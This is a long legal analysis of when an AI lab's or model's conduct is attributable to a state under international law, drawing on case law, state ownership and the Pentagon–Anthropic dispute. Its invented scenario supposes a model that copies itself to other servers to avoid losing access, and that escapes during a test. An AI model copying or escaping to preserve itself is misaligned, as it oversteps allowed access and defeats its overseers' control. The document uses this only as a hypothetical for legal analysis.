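*The home state ordered an operation in which copying was foreseeable.* Suppose its cyber command hired the developer to get the model into a criminal gang's servers in the injured state and watch them for a month. Officials knew from earlier tests that the model sometimes copied itself when it was about to lose access, but they neither ordered nor prohibited copying. On the tenth day, the gang began to wipe a server, and the model copied itself to another server.

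The result here depends on how the operation was run. If officials chose the servers, read daily reports and could stop the model at any time, the injured state has a good argument that the home state had effective control. The copying kept the surveillance going, so it was probably an integral part of the operation. A written ban on copying would not have prevented attribution to the home state, because conduct under effective control remains attributable even when someone ignores an instruction.

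If the officials only set the goal and waited for a report at the end of the month, the injured state would have to rely on the instructions. It would argue that copying was a way of carrying out the surveillance. The home state would reply that it had asked for surveillance, not replication. That reply is weaker if entering the servers was itself unlawful, because the commentary protects states that give lawful instructions. It is stronger if the contract named the only servers the model could use.

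Article 8 does not make a state responsible for conduct just because the state could have foreseen it. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ treated American awareness of alleged abuses as relevant to whether the United States' own actions were lawful, not as a reason to attribute the contras' conduct to it. But what the officials knew about the model can help show what the mission included. If they knew that the model copied itself to keep access and told the developer to keep access at all costs, they could hardly claim that the copying was outside the mission.

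The home state would not, however, be responsible under Article 8 if the model had copied itself to a university's computers to finish a task for another customer. The copying would have no real connection with the surveillance, even though it happened during the same month.

Suppose the home state's only involvement was to fund half of the developer's research, and the model escaped during a test that the developer designed and ran alone. The developer's conduct would not be attributable to the state. In *Nicaragua*, the United States gave the contras money, weapons, training and help with targets, and even that was not enough to make their conduct attributable to it. Funding alone would not meet the ICTY's looser test either, even if the developer were an armed group.

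The home state could still be responsible for the funding itself if the treaty forbade states to finance the development of self-replicating systems. Paying the grant would be the state's own act, much as arming the contras was the United States', so the injured state would not need to show that the developer's conduct was attributable to the home state under Article 8.

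## Judging government contracts, licences, funding and orders to AI labs

A government usually has more than one link to a private lab. It may regulate the lab, fund its research, buy its models for the army and have the legal power to shut it down, and an injured state will probably plead all of these together. Under Article 8, each link matters only if officials used it to get the lab to do the particular thing the injured state complains about.

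From weakest to strongest, the usual links are roughly these:

| Link between the government and the lab | Could it meet Article 8? |
|---|---|
| General regulation and reporting duties | No |
| Power to halt or restrict a model | Not by itself |
| Funding, computing power or land | Not by itself |
| Procurement and classified deployment | Only for tasks that officials set |
| Legal duty to assist intelligence services | Only once a service makes a specific request |
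| Express clearance of one training run | Disputed, and probably not |
| Compulsory order to a named lab | Yes, for what the order requires |
| Tasking a named operation | Yes |

The order is approximate, since a detailed contract can involve more direction than a vaguely worded order.

### General rules and recommendations

Viñuales writes in *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration* that an instruction has to be specific and imperative, in law or in practice. General policies do not meet this test. In *Hamester*, for example, the tribunal did not treat Ghana's policy on the fair distribution of cocoa as an instruction to the Cocoa Board.

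AI safety laws such as California's SB 53 are binding, but they apply to all large developers and mostly require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. A lab that files such a report is complying with regulation, and the report is no more an act of the state than a taxpayer's return is. The laws also don't let officials choose what a lab trains.

Recommendations are an even weaker basis for attributing a lab's conduct to the state. In 2026 the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's chief executive, it advocated steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside labs (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A lab that follows this advice has made its own decision, provided it could realistically have declined.

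### The power to stop a lab

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) counts the power to frustrate an operation as part of effective control. The power to stop a lab does not establish effective control by itself. A government can stop almost any business on its territory, so if that power were enough, it would be responsible for nearly everything companies do there.

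A regulator that can only block a lab's work leaves the lab to decide what to build and how. It begins to direct the lab if it uses the threat of a halt to make those decisions itself. For example, it might let a training run continue only if the lab teaches the model to break into a particular country's networks.

A regulator's order to halt a model is an instruction from the state. Suppose a regulator orders a lab to switch off a model that hospitals in another country rely on. If the lab complies, the shutdown is attributable to the state, but the way the lab trained the model is still the lab's own conduct.

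### Money, computing power and land

Funding alone does not make a lab's conduct attributable to the state, as *Nicaragua* showed, and Chen and colleagues take the same view of supplying tools. Computing power is such a tool, even when a lab could not train its model without it. Leasing public land for a data centre is a weaker link, because a landlord does not normally know what the tenant is computing.

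Conditions attached to government support can affect whether a lab's conduct counts as an act of the state. If a grant agreement requires the lab to run a particular experiment that officials designed, the lab runs that experiment on the state's instructions. If government staff decide which jobs run on a government-owned computing cluster, and with what settings, the injured state can argue that the staff directed those jobs. Taking shares in return for support also raises the issue of state ownership.

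### Military contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Article 4 already covers soldiers who use a model the army has bought, so Article 8 matters only for what the lab itself does. Installing a model on a classified network, or employing engineers with security clearances, shows that the government trusts the lab with secrets, but not that officials direct its work. If an officer gives those engineers a task during an operation, however, they carry it out on the state's instructions.

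The dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic shows how little control a large military customer may have over its supplier. In 2024, the military began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in connection with various operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later objected to Anthropic's contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

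Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

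The government had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, and they led to separate cases. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". The court set aside one designation on 27 August. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI use.

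The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it.

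All this is good evidence that the US government did not have general control over Anthropic. The company refused a direct demand from the head of the department, and the government's case depended on the fear that the company would change the model against the department's wishes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government by objecting that a vendor in Anthropic's position "reserves control" over lawful military uses of its technology. An injured state would find it hard to argue that the same vendor was under the government's control.

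Hegseth's demand was specific and came with a deadline, so it looks like an instruction. But Anthropic refused, and when a company refuses an instruction, there is no conduct to attribute to the state. If Anthropic had retrained Claude for autonomous weapons because officials told it to, it would have been acting on the state's instructions.

Accepting only the "any lawful use" term would have had much less effect. It would have let the military use Claude more widely without giving officials any say in how Anthropic trained its next model.

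A company can reject one contract term and still carry out a particular task under close government supervision, so the dispute does not show that Anthropic was independent of the government in everything it did, let alone that every American lab is. The American judges were applying procurement law and the US Constitution, and did not have to decide whether any of Anthropic's conduct was an act of the United States under international law.

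### A legal duty to assist intelligence services

Some states can require companies to help their intelligence services. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. This general duty does not mean that every Chinese lab acts for the Chinese state. The law does not specify which model a lab must train or which computer it must access, so it does not prove that officials instructed the lab to do either.

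When an intelligence service asks for a copy of a model and the lab is not free to refuse, the lab hands over the copy on the state's instructions. Whatever the service then does with the copy is the conduct of a state organ. The request does not cover the lab's earlier training of the model or its business with other customers.

Article 5 can also apply when the law requires a company to assist the state. Chen and colleagues give the example of internet providers that must carry out surveillance by law. Those companies exercise a public power over other people, whereas a lab that only hands over its own software does not. Article 5 is therefore the better provision to plead when a lab monitors citizens under a statute, and Article 8 when it carries out a secret government request.

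### Clearance of a specific act in *Bayindir v. Pakistan*

*Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009) is the best authority for treating government permission as enough to make conduct an act of the state. It is an award by a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Bayindir, a Turkish construction company, was building a motorway for Pakistan's National Highway Authority, which expelled it from the project in 2001. Bayindir claimed that the expulsion breached an investment treaty between Turkey and Pakistan.

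The tribunal first rejected attribution under Article 4 because the Authority was a separate legal person. It then rejected attribution under Article 5. The Authority had governmental powers, including collecting tolls and ejecting unauthorised occupants, but the tribunal was not persuaded on the evidence that it had used them in its dealings with Bayindir.

Bayindir's argument under Article 8 succeeded because of a meeting on 12 April 2001, at which Pakistan's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, cleared the Authority's chairman to use the contract's remedies, including termination. The minister of communications confirmed that the Authority could not have terminated the contract without some guidance from higher levels of government. Since every act Bayindir complained of followed directly from the termination, the tribunal attributed them all to Pakistan. It still dismissed Bayindir's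 claims because it found no breach of the treaty.

The tribunal knew that its standard was generous. It acknowledged that other areas, such as foreign armed intervention, might require a different level of control, but thought the approach used there did not always suit international economic law.

Viñuales, who attended the merits hearing in *Bayindir* as a lawyer from the presiding arbitrator's firm, thinks permission should not normally lead to attribution. Unlike with an instruction, the company initiates the act, and the official who permits it may not know the details. He accepts the result in *Bayindir* only because power in Pakistan was very concentrated, the clearance came from the ruler personally, and the claimant could prove it. Otherwise, everything that happens in a highly centralised state might count as that state's act, on the assumption that nothing happens there without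 approval.

His objection is convincing, because *Bosnian Genocide* requires a special rule to depart from the ordinary test, and the tribunal did not identify one. An injured state can cite the award, but it should not rely on government clearance alone.

### Whether a licence to train would make the training the state's

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would give governments far more power over training. He named five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government to have the power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The November proposal also covers training inside the company.

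In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains how this would work. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could then block an internal training run through a defined administrative process. A qualified agency would also hold back models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security measures. Parekh calls the combination something close to a "license to train".

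If a run may go ahead unless the agency blocks it, the agency's silence is not the express clearance that Musharraf gave, so even *Bayindir* would not support attribution. If the lab needs written approval before each run, the injured state has a better argument, because an official has approved a specific act. That approval would still differ from Musharraf's, since the agency would be applying published safety criteria to a plan the lab devised for its own reasons.

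What the agency approved also matters. In *Bayindir*, Musharraf approved the termination, the act that led to the claim. An agency that licenses a training run has not approved the model's later escape. If the injured state in the invented case complains only about the copying, the licence is probably too remote to attribute the copying to the state, even on the *Bayindir* approach.

A treaty that forbids states to *develop* self-replicating models creates a greater risk for the home state, because the licensed training may itself be the forbidden act. If the agency sees test results showing that a model can copy itself and still approves further training, a tribunal that followed *Bayindir* could attribute the training to the home state. On Viñuales's approach, the training would remain private conduct, but the agency's decision to approve it would be the home state's own act and might breach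 a duty to prevent such development.

Licence conditions can restrict a lab, for example by requiring it to keep a model offline, or direct it, for example by requiring it to train the model on a particular military task. A waiting period is a restriction, such as the one Amodei proposes, which would legally require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to an earlier post by Parekh. Anthropic has, by its own decision, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

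Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Parekh compares them to bank examiners who work on site. Evaluators could learn a great deal about a training run without directing it. In *Hamester*, the tribunal held that the government did not have effective control of the Cocoa Board merely because it was informed and discussed the matter with the parties. That reasoning would not cover an evaluator who gave the engineers orders.

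Treating licensing as control would also have the practical disadvantage of discouraging the supervision that a red-lines treaty is likely to need. A government would become responsible for every training run it examined, and could avoid that responsibility by not examining them.

### Compulsory orders and named operations

A compulsory order supplies what a licence lacks, because the push comes from the government and the order can specify the act. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president require companies to accept certain defence contracts and perform them before other work. Its effect on attribution depends on what the order requires:

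- If officials order a lab to supply the army before its other customers, the early delivery is on the state's instructions, but the lab's training methods remain its own.
- If officials order the lab to build a version of its model without safeguards, the building is on the state's instructions as well. It is less clear that the Act allows this, but an order without a sound basis in domestic law is still an instruction for the purposes of Article 8.

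A lab's reluctance can help prove that the government drove the decision. In *EDF v. Romania*, an investment tribunal looked for a conflict between a company's commercial interest and what the state wanted. Viñuales treats such a conflict as useful evidence but not a requirement, since a company can follow a state's order and also profit from it.

A state's link to a lab's conduct is strongest when the state tasks the lab with a specific operation. Chen and colleagues repeat an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in which a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program. Officials oversee the production and make sure the program reaches the intended targets. An AI lab would be in the same position if a cyber command gave it a list of servers, chose the date and supervised the model's attack.

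Viñuales argues that effective control is the overall test for Article 8, so instructions alone are not enough. Chen and colleagues treat instructions as a separate basis for attribution and add that the instructions need not be particularly detailed. Treating instructions separately fits the ICJ's wording better, since the Court referred to a state's instructions "or" its effective control. An injured state should still try to prove both that officials gave the order and that they supervised the work.

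### Who has to prove control, and to what standard

The injured state has to prove the facts that establish attribution, so the home state in the invented case does not have to prove that it left the developer alone. Chen and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, find that existing law does not reverse this burden for cyber operations. Some writers would reverse it because the state where an operation began usually has better access to the evidence.

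The ILC Articles do not set a standard of proof, and international courts do not all use the same one. For charges of exceptional gravity, the ICJ requires evidence that is "fully conclusive". In *Bosnian Genocide* it applied this standard to attribution as well as to the killings. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

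A charge that a government had directed a lab to help make a biological weapon might count as exceptionally grave, but a charge over one unauthorised copy of a model on a foreign server probably would not. If the charge is close to that serious, the injured state should prepare its evidence for the higher standard.

A state can take countermeasures without first convincing a court, but it bears the risk of being wrong about attribution. Governments are fairly vague about how confident they need to be. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations does not justify a lower standard. The Chinese members of the group think international law requires some minimum level of evidence before a state responds, while the European members find no prescribed standard outside courts and tribunals.

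### When a tribunal can infer control

Direct proof of a secret order is rare, so the order may have to be inferred from other evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held that Albania's control over its waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control could make direct evidence impossible to obtain, the Court allowed the victim state to rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. Such evidence is strongest when several facts point to only one conclusion.

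The injured state in the invented case could ask for the same latitude, because the developer's offices and the regulator's files are in the home state. Suppose officials met the developer on Monday, the developer changed the model's task on Tuesday, and the model entered a server on the officials' list on Wednesday. A tribunal might infer an instruction from that sequence, but it could not infer one from the meeting alone, because the meeting might have been about something unrelated, such as taxes.

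The injured state also cannot count on a tribunal to fill gaps in the evidence left by secret files. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia produced records of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the ICJ declined to order it to produce the full versions.

### What contracts, tasking records and model logs can prove

A contract is good evidence of what officials were entitled to demand. The most useful clauses cover who sets the tasks, who approves changes to the model and who can override the lab's staff. But the contract does not prove that officials gave any orders. Viñuales requires evidence that the state used its control over a company to make it perform the specific act.

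Tasking records, such as work orders, emails, meeting minutes and messages between officials and engineers, fill that gap. In *Bayindir*, testimony at the hearing established what Musharraf had cleared, and Pakistan's lawyers had conceded that the government was involved. An injured state should therefore look for witnesses and official statements as well as documents.

Model logs can show which account set a task, what instructions the model received and which servers it reached. They may also show whether officials were watching and could have intervened. Investigators still have to connect the account to a person and that person to the state, because an engineer may have typed an official's order or acted alone. If they use AI tools to analyse the logs, they should be able to explain how the tools reached their results.

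The injured state might be tempted to break into the developer's systems to get the logs. Courts have no general rule against using illegally obtained evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ condemned Britain's unlawful minesweeping in Albanian waters but relied on the evidence Britain found there. The Chinese members of the group would in principle reject such evidence. The European members would let a state use the evidence outside court, but would still hold the state responsible for the break-in.

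### Facts that people often mistake for control

Relying on a lab's nationality is probably the most common mistake, and the location of the servers it used is little better as evidence. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that evidence an operation came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

Shared interests are just as unreliable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and supports American export controls on China. His company and the US government largely agree on those points, yet they have spent most of 2026 in court against each other. A lab may also help its government's foreign policy simply because doing so is profitable.

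Public praise for a lab can be mistaken for an instruction. The ICJ did not treat Ayatollah Khomeini's public calls to attack the United States as authority for the seizure of the Tehran embassy, and noted that the militants reportedly claimed to have planned it themselves. Calling a lab a national champion is even weaker evidence that a minister authorised a particular training run. Praise given only after the conduct at issue cannot have been an instruction, though it may matter under Article 11.

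Lawyers should also be careful with public accusations by other governments. Officials often say that another state is "highly likely" to be behind an operation. They may be right, but Chen and colleagues distinguish such political attribution from legal attribution, which requires evidence of one of the connections in Articles 4 to 11. Accusations from several governments add no further evidence if they all repeat the same intelligence assessment.

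## Comparing state-owned and nationalised AI projects

So far the developer in the invented case has been a private company, but governments now own parts of some AI companies and run AI projects of their own. Under the ILC Articles, owning a lab does not by itself make a state responsible for the lab's conduct. It matters much more whether the lab is an organ of the state, and a government can own a lab entirely without the lab being one.

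### Who is an organ of the state

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state, whatever the organ's functions or rank. An organ includes any person or body that has that status under the state's own law. The commentary in the United Nations volume defines the term very broadly. After the Second World War, for example, claims commissions consistently attributed the acts of mayors and police officers to their states.

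The injured state does not have to prove that anyone controlled the organ, because a state can act only through people, and its organs are the people through whom it acts. If army engineers had run the test in the invented case, their conduct would be attributed to the state even if the defence minister had never heard of the test.

The conduct of local government also counts as an act of the national state. In 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national. The decision lay with Arizona's governor, and the Court held that the governor had to act in line with the country's international obligations. The conduct of an AI lab that is a department of a city government is therefore also an act of the national state.

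If a body is otherwise part of the government, its conduct is attributed to the state even if it has a separate legal personality. Viñuales gives the example of *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan*, in which an Australian company complained that the province of Balochistan had refused it a mining lease. Balochistan is a separate legal person under Pakistani law, but the tribunal still attributed its conduct to Pakistan.

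The main limit is that the organ must act in an official capacity. In *Mallén* (1927), a claims commission attributed to the state an act that an official committed by abusing his office, but not another that he committed as a private individual. A government engineer who runs a forbidden test on the ministry's model late at night is probably still acting officially. If the engineer secretly uses the ministry's computers to build a model for a friend's company, the home state has a better defence. The tribunal in *Gavrilović v. Croatia* said that purely private acts are not attributable even when the official uses state-provided equipment.

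### When a separate body counts as an organ in fact

A government cannot avoid Article 4 merely by passing a law that says its AI lab is not an organ, if the lab truly acts as one. According to the commentary, the word "includes" in the article prevents a state from escaping responsibility this way.

According to Distefano and Hêche's *L'organe de facto dans la responsabilité internationale* (2015), Ago's 1971 draft covered only people who were organs under domestic law. In 1973 Ago accepted that others might exceptionally be organs in fact, but he thought the Commission did not need to go into such details yet. The ICJ later set the test for an organ in fact in *Bosnian Genocide*. It required "complete dependence" on the state, meaning that the body's independence is purely fictitious, and added that such a finding must be exceptional.

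The Bosnian Serb forces did not meet the test of complete dependence, although they could not have carried on their main military activities without Yugoslav support. Their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade about strategy, which showed some real independence. Viñuales draws several other factors from the ICJ's judgments, including whether there is a single chain of command, who selects and pays the leaders, and whether the state actually used its means of control. Courts do sometimes find complete dependence, as in the earlier ruling on the separatists in eastern Ukraine.

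Proving that a body is completely dependent on a state helps an injured state considerably, because everything the body does in an official capacity is then attributable to the state it depends on, including conduct that breaks that state's orders. Under Article 8, the injured state must instead prove instructions, direction or control for the particular operation.

Distefano and Hêche argue that the ICJ's complete dependence test closely resembles the overall control test of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY), and that the ICJ therefore accepted under Article 4 much of what it had rejected under Article 8. The tests do have similar effects, because both cover a group's conduct in general, but complete dependence has a much higher threshold. The ICTY found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army, while the ICJ found that the same army was not completely dependent on Yugoslavia.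 An AI lab that merely plans its work with a ministry might resemble a group under overall control without being close to complete dependence.

Investment tribunals have made the test more practical for companies. In *Almås v. Poland*, a tribunal chaired by Crawford looked for core governmental functions, direct day-to-day subordination to central government, or no operational autonomy. It held that Poland's Agricultural Property Agency was not a de facto organ. The tribunal in *Ortiz v. Algeria* applied the same factors to three Algerian bodies and held that none of them was a de facto organ.

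An AI company would probably meet the test if a ministry chose its managers, decided which models it trained and approved every experiment, and the company had never been able to refuse the ministry. Getting all its money from the ministry would not be enough, especially if its managers had once turned down a project that the ministry wanted.

### Why owning a company does not make its conduct the state's

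Rajavuori's *Between States and Firms* links the revival of state ownership in this century to bailouts, national champions and the rise of sovereign wealth funds. The Commission's 2001 commentary on Article 8 already dealt with state-owned companies. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, except where the corporate form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. A state is therefore not responsible for a company's later conduct merely because it set the company up, even by a special law. The conduct can be attributed to the state if the company exercises governmental authority under Article 5, or if the state uses its ownership specifically to achieve a particular result.

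The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had already taken this approach in 1985. Bank Tejarat, an Iranian state-owned bank, had taken control of a building belonging to American claimants. The tribunal found that the bank had not acted on the government's instructions or otherwise performed governmental functions.

An injured state could cite *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000) for a more generous rule. Maffezini, an Argentine investor in a chemical plant in Galicia, complained about a regional development company that Spanish public bodies largely owned. The tribunal held that state ownership created a rebuttable presumption that the company was a state entity, and then looked at what the company did. It attributed to Spain a transfer of 30 million pesetas out of Maffezini's account, but not the company's commercial advice about the plant.

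The *Maffezini* presumption would be very useful against a state that owned an AI lab, because the state would have to prove that the lab was independent. But the decision came before the final text of the ILC Articles and before *Bosnian Genocide*. The tribunal in *Almås* found *Maffezini* "not particularly helpful" on organs in fact, and Viñuales thinks the *Maffezini* tests no longer reflect general international law, if they ever did.

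*Tulip v. Turkey* (2014) is the safer guide. Turkey's public housing agency controlled a company called Emlak as a shareholder, and Emlak ended a Dutch investor's contract to develop property in Istanbul. The tribunal refused to presume from the agency's shareholding that Emlak was part of the state. It also distinguished sovereign direction of the company from the ordinary control a majority shareholder exercises to protect the company's commercial interests. It found only ordinary control, so Turkey was not responsible for the termination.

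Some tribunals have attributed the conduct of state-owned companies to the state, but they relied on more than shares:

- In *Deutsche Bank v. Sri Lanka*, the country's own Supreme Court had described "deep and pervasive State control" of the state oil company.
- In *Flemingo DutyFree v. Poland*, a government official had declared that the state airports enterprise operated "within the structure of the Ministry".
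- In *Nykomb v. Latvia*, the state power company had no commercial freedom.

Some of these awards are less clear than others about which article the tribunal applied, so they are mainly useful to an injured state as a guide to evidence. The Polish case suggests searching speeches and parliamentary answers. If a minister has said that the ministry runs everything at the national AI company, that statement could be used as evidence against the state.

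A sovereign wealth fund adds another body between the state and the company. Peterson (2026), in *Attribution and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, counts more than 100 of these funds, which manage over $15 trillion, and explains that they are hard to place in the law of responsibility because their varied structures can blur the line between public and private. Peterson asks whether a state can be responsible when its fund holds shares in, controls, or partners with companies linked to abuses.

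A fund that is an office of the finance ministry is an organ of the state, so its decisions to buy shares or cast votes are acts of the state. If the fund is a separate company, its conduct has to pass one of the other tests. Either way, a training run by the lab in which the fund invests is an act of the state only if the run has its own connection to the state.

Peterson's main example comes from a 2024 Human Rights Watch report on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. According to the report, Saudi agents flew to Istanbul, where the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, on two planes owned by a company that the fund controlled. The state agents' acts there could be attributed to Saudi Arabia without relying on the fund. The fund matters only for a separate complaint about providing the planes, in which the injured party would have to show who arranged them and on whose orders.

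### The invented case under six forms of ownership

Suppose that the facts of the invented case stay the same and only the ownership of the lab varies.

| Form of the project | Route to attribution | Likely result | Decisive fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab | Article 8 | The copying is private | Whether officials ordered or ran the test |
| Private lab with the state or a sovereign fund as a shareholder | Article 8 | The copying is private, but the state's votes are its own acts | Whether the state used its shares to bring about the test |
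| State-owned company | Article 8, or Article 4 if it is completely dependent | Usually the company's own conduct | How much real freedom the company had |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | Article 8, and sometimes Article 5 | Often the state's act | Whether the test was part of the work that officials set |
| Ministry or military project | Article 4 | The state's act | Whether the staff acted in an official capacity |
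| Project shared by several states | Article 4, or the 2011 articles on international organisations | The act of each state, or of the organisation | Whether the project is a legal person under international law |

The results in the third and fourth rows are the least certain because both depend on how the lab works from day to day. A state-owned company can be freer from state control than a contractor.

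### Private labs with a state shareholder

China has the most examples of this form. Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) describes a technology sector that thrives on state-backed investment. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the latest funding round of DeepSeek, an AI developer.

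DeepSeek also shows that the size of an investment is a poor guide to control. The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors in an earlier round, in June 2026, had to put their money into a limited partnership managed by the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, concluded that the deal secured Liang's hold on the company. Investors in such a partnership normally do not manage it. If the state-backed institutions invested on similar terms, their money would give them little say over what DeepSeek trains. An injured state would do better to look for direct orders from officials, which do not depend on owning shares.

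A tiny holding can also carry large powers. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Governments often call such a holding a special management share or golden share. One director can learn what a company is doing and argue against it, but cannot normally run its tests. A golden share with a veto gives the state a power much like a regulator's power to halt a model.

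The United States is moving in the same direction. The government has taken significant holdings in Intel, GlobalFoundries and US Steel, according to Prospect, and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts equity stakes or golden shares in dozens of companies. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly proposed that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

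A passive 5% stake would make almost no difference to attribution, but a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the government a larger and more active stake. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, subject to Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says that the government would get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call.

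If the bill passed, the fund's board would almost certainly be an organ of the United States, since a federal law would create it and the president would choose its members. Its votes would therefore be acts of the United States. The companies would remain separate, however, and a fund with exactly half the votes could block a decision but not pass one alone. If engineers ran a test that the fund's representatives had never discussed, an escape during that test would still be private conduct.

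The result might be different if the fund did get its way. The tribunal in *Tulip* excused Turkey partly because a shareholder may look after a company's commercial interests without acting as a sovereign. The fund's members could not easily make that argument. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, they would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and other public goals as well as financial solvency. Suppose they used their votes to make a company abandon a product that threatened jobs, and a foreign government complained that this broke a trade agreement. The United States would be using its ownership to achieve a particular result, and the Commission's commentary supports attribution in that situation.

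### State-owned companies and research institutes

The Gulf states have gone further than taking minority stakes in AI companies. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. Under the rule in *Tulip*, neither the fund's ownership nor the company's national importance makes Humain's conduct the conduct of Saudi Arabia. If Humain trained models to sell to businesses and its managers decided how to test them, a model's escape during a test would probably be the company's own act.

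The chairman's other roles complicate this, because he is both crown prince and prime minister. If he told the company to run a particular test, Saudi Arabia would argue that he spoke as chairman. The injured state would reply that no employee could tell the difference, and that a head of government who gives an order is hard to treat as a private businessman. The reply seems stronger, at least where the order served a government policy. In *Bayindir*, too, the concentration of power in one ruler helped persuade Viñuales that the result was right. But the injured state would still have to prove that the chairman gave the order, and his position alone is not enough to prove it.

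The Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon models, belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. If local law makes the institute part of that government, Article 4 applies directly, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would be responsible for the institute's conduct even though Abu Dhabi is only one of the country's seven emirates. If the institute is a separate body, the injured state would have to show that the institute depends completely on the UAE or has some other link to it.

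The term "state-backed" hides the most important difference between state-owned and nationalised AI labs. A lawyer should start with the law or decree that created the lab, then find out who approves its budget and whether its managers can refuse a government request.

### Laboratories run by contractors and by ministries

The United States has long used private contractors to run government-owned laboratories. Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, belongs to the Department of Energy, but a private company, Triad National Security, manages it and employs most of its staff. In November 2025 the president signed an executive order, the Genesis Mission, directing the department to build an AI platform for science that draws on its national laboratories, so this arrangement now extends to AI as well as nuclear weapons.

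If the model escaped from such a laboratory, the home state would argue, usually correctly, that the contractor's employees are not government officials, so Article 4 does not cover them automatically. But a company that exists only to run one government laboratory, on government land and with government money, has much less freedom to choose its work than a commercial lab. If the department had put the test in the laboratory's work plan and department officials had supervised it, Article 8 would probably apply. Article 5 could also apply if the law had given the contractor a governmental function, such as building weapons for the armed forces.

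The home state would be in a better position if the contractor had run the test for a commercial customer renting time on the machines. This would be true even if the government owned the building and the computers.

Most of these arguments don't arise when a ministry or the military runs the project. The staff are officials, so the injured state only has to show that they were doing their jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is part of a government department, although it tests models rather than building the most powerful ones. If a manager at a ministry's lab ignored a ban on internet access, the test would still be attributable to the state under Article 7. The security team's failure to contain the model and the four-day delay after the alarm would also be attributable.

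Full nationalisation could take forms that differ in whether the lab's conduct is attributable to the state. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. A government could act on that argument by buying every share in a lab and leaving its managers in place. The lab would then be a state-owned company, and its conduct would usually not be attributable to the state. If the government instead turned the lab into a department, everything its staff did in their official capacity would be the state's conduct.

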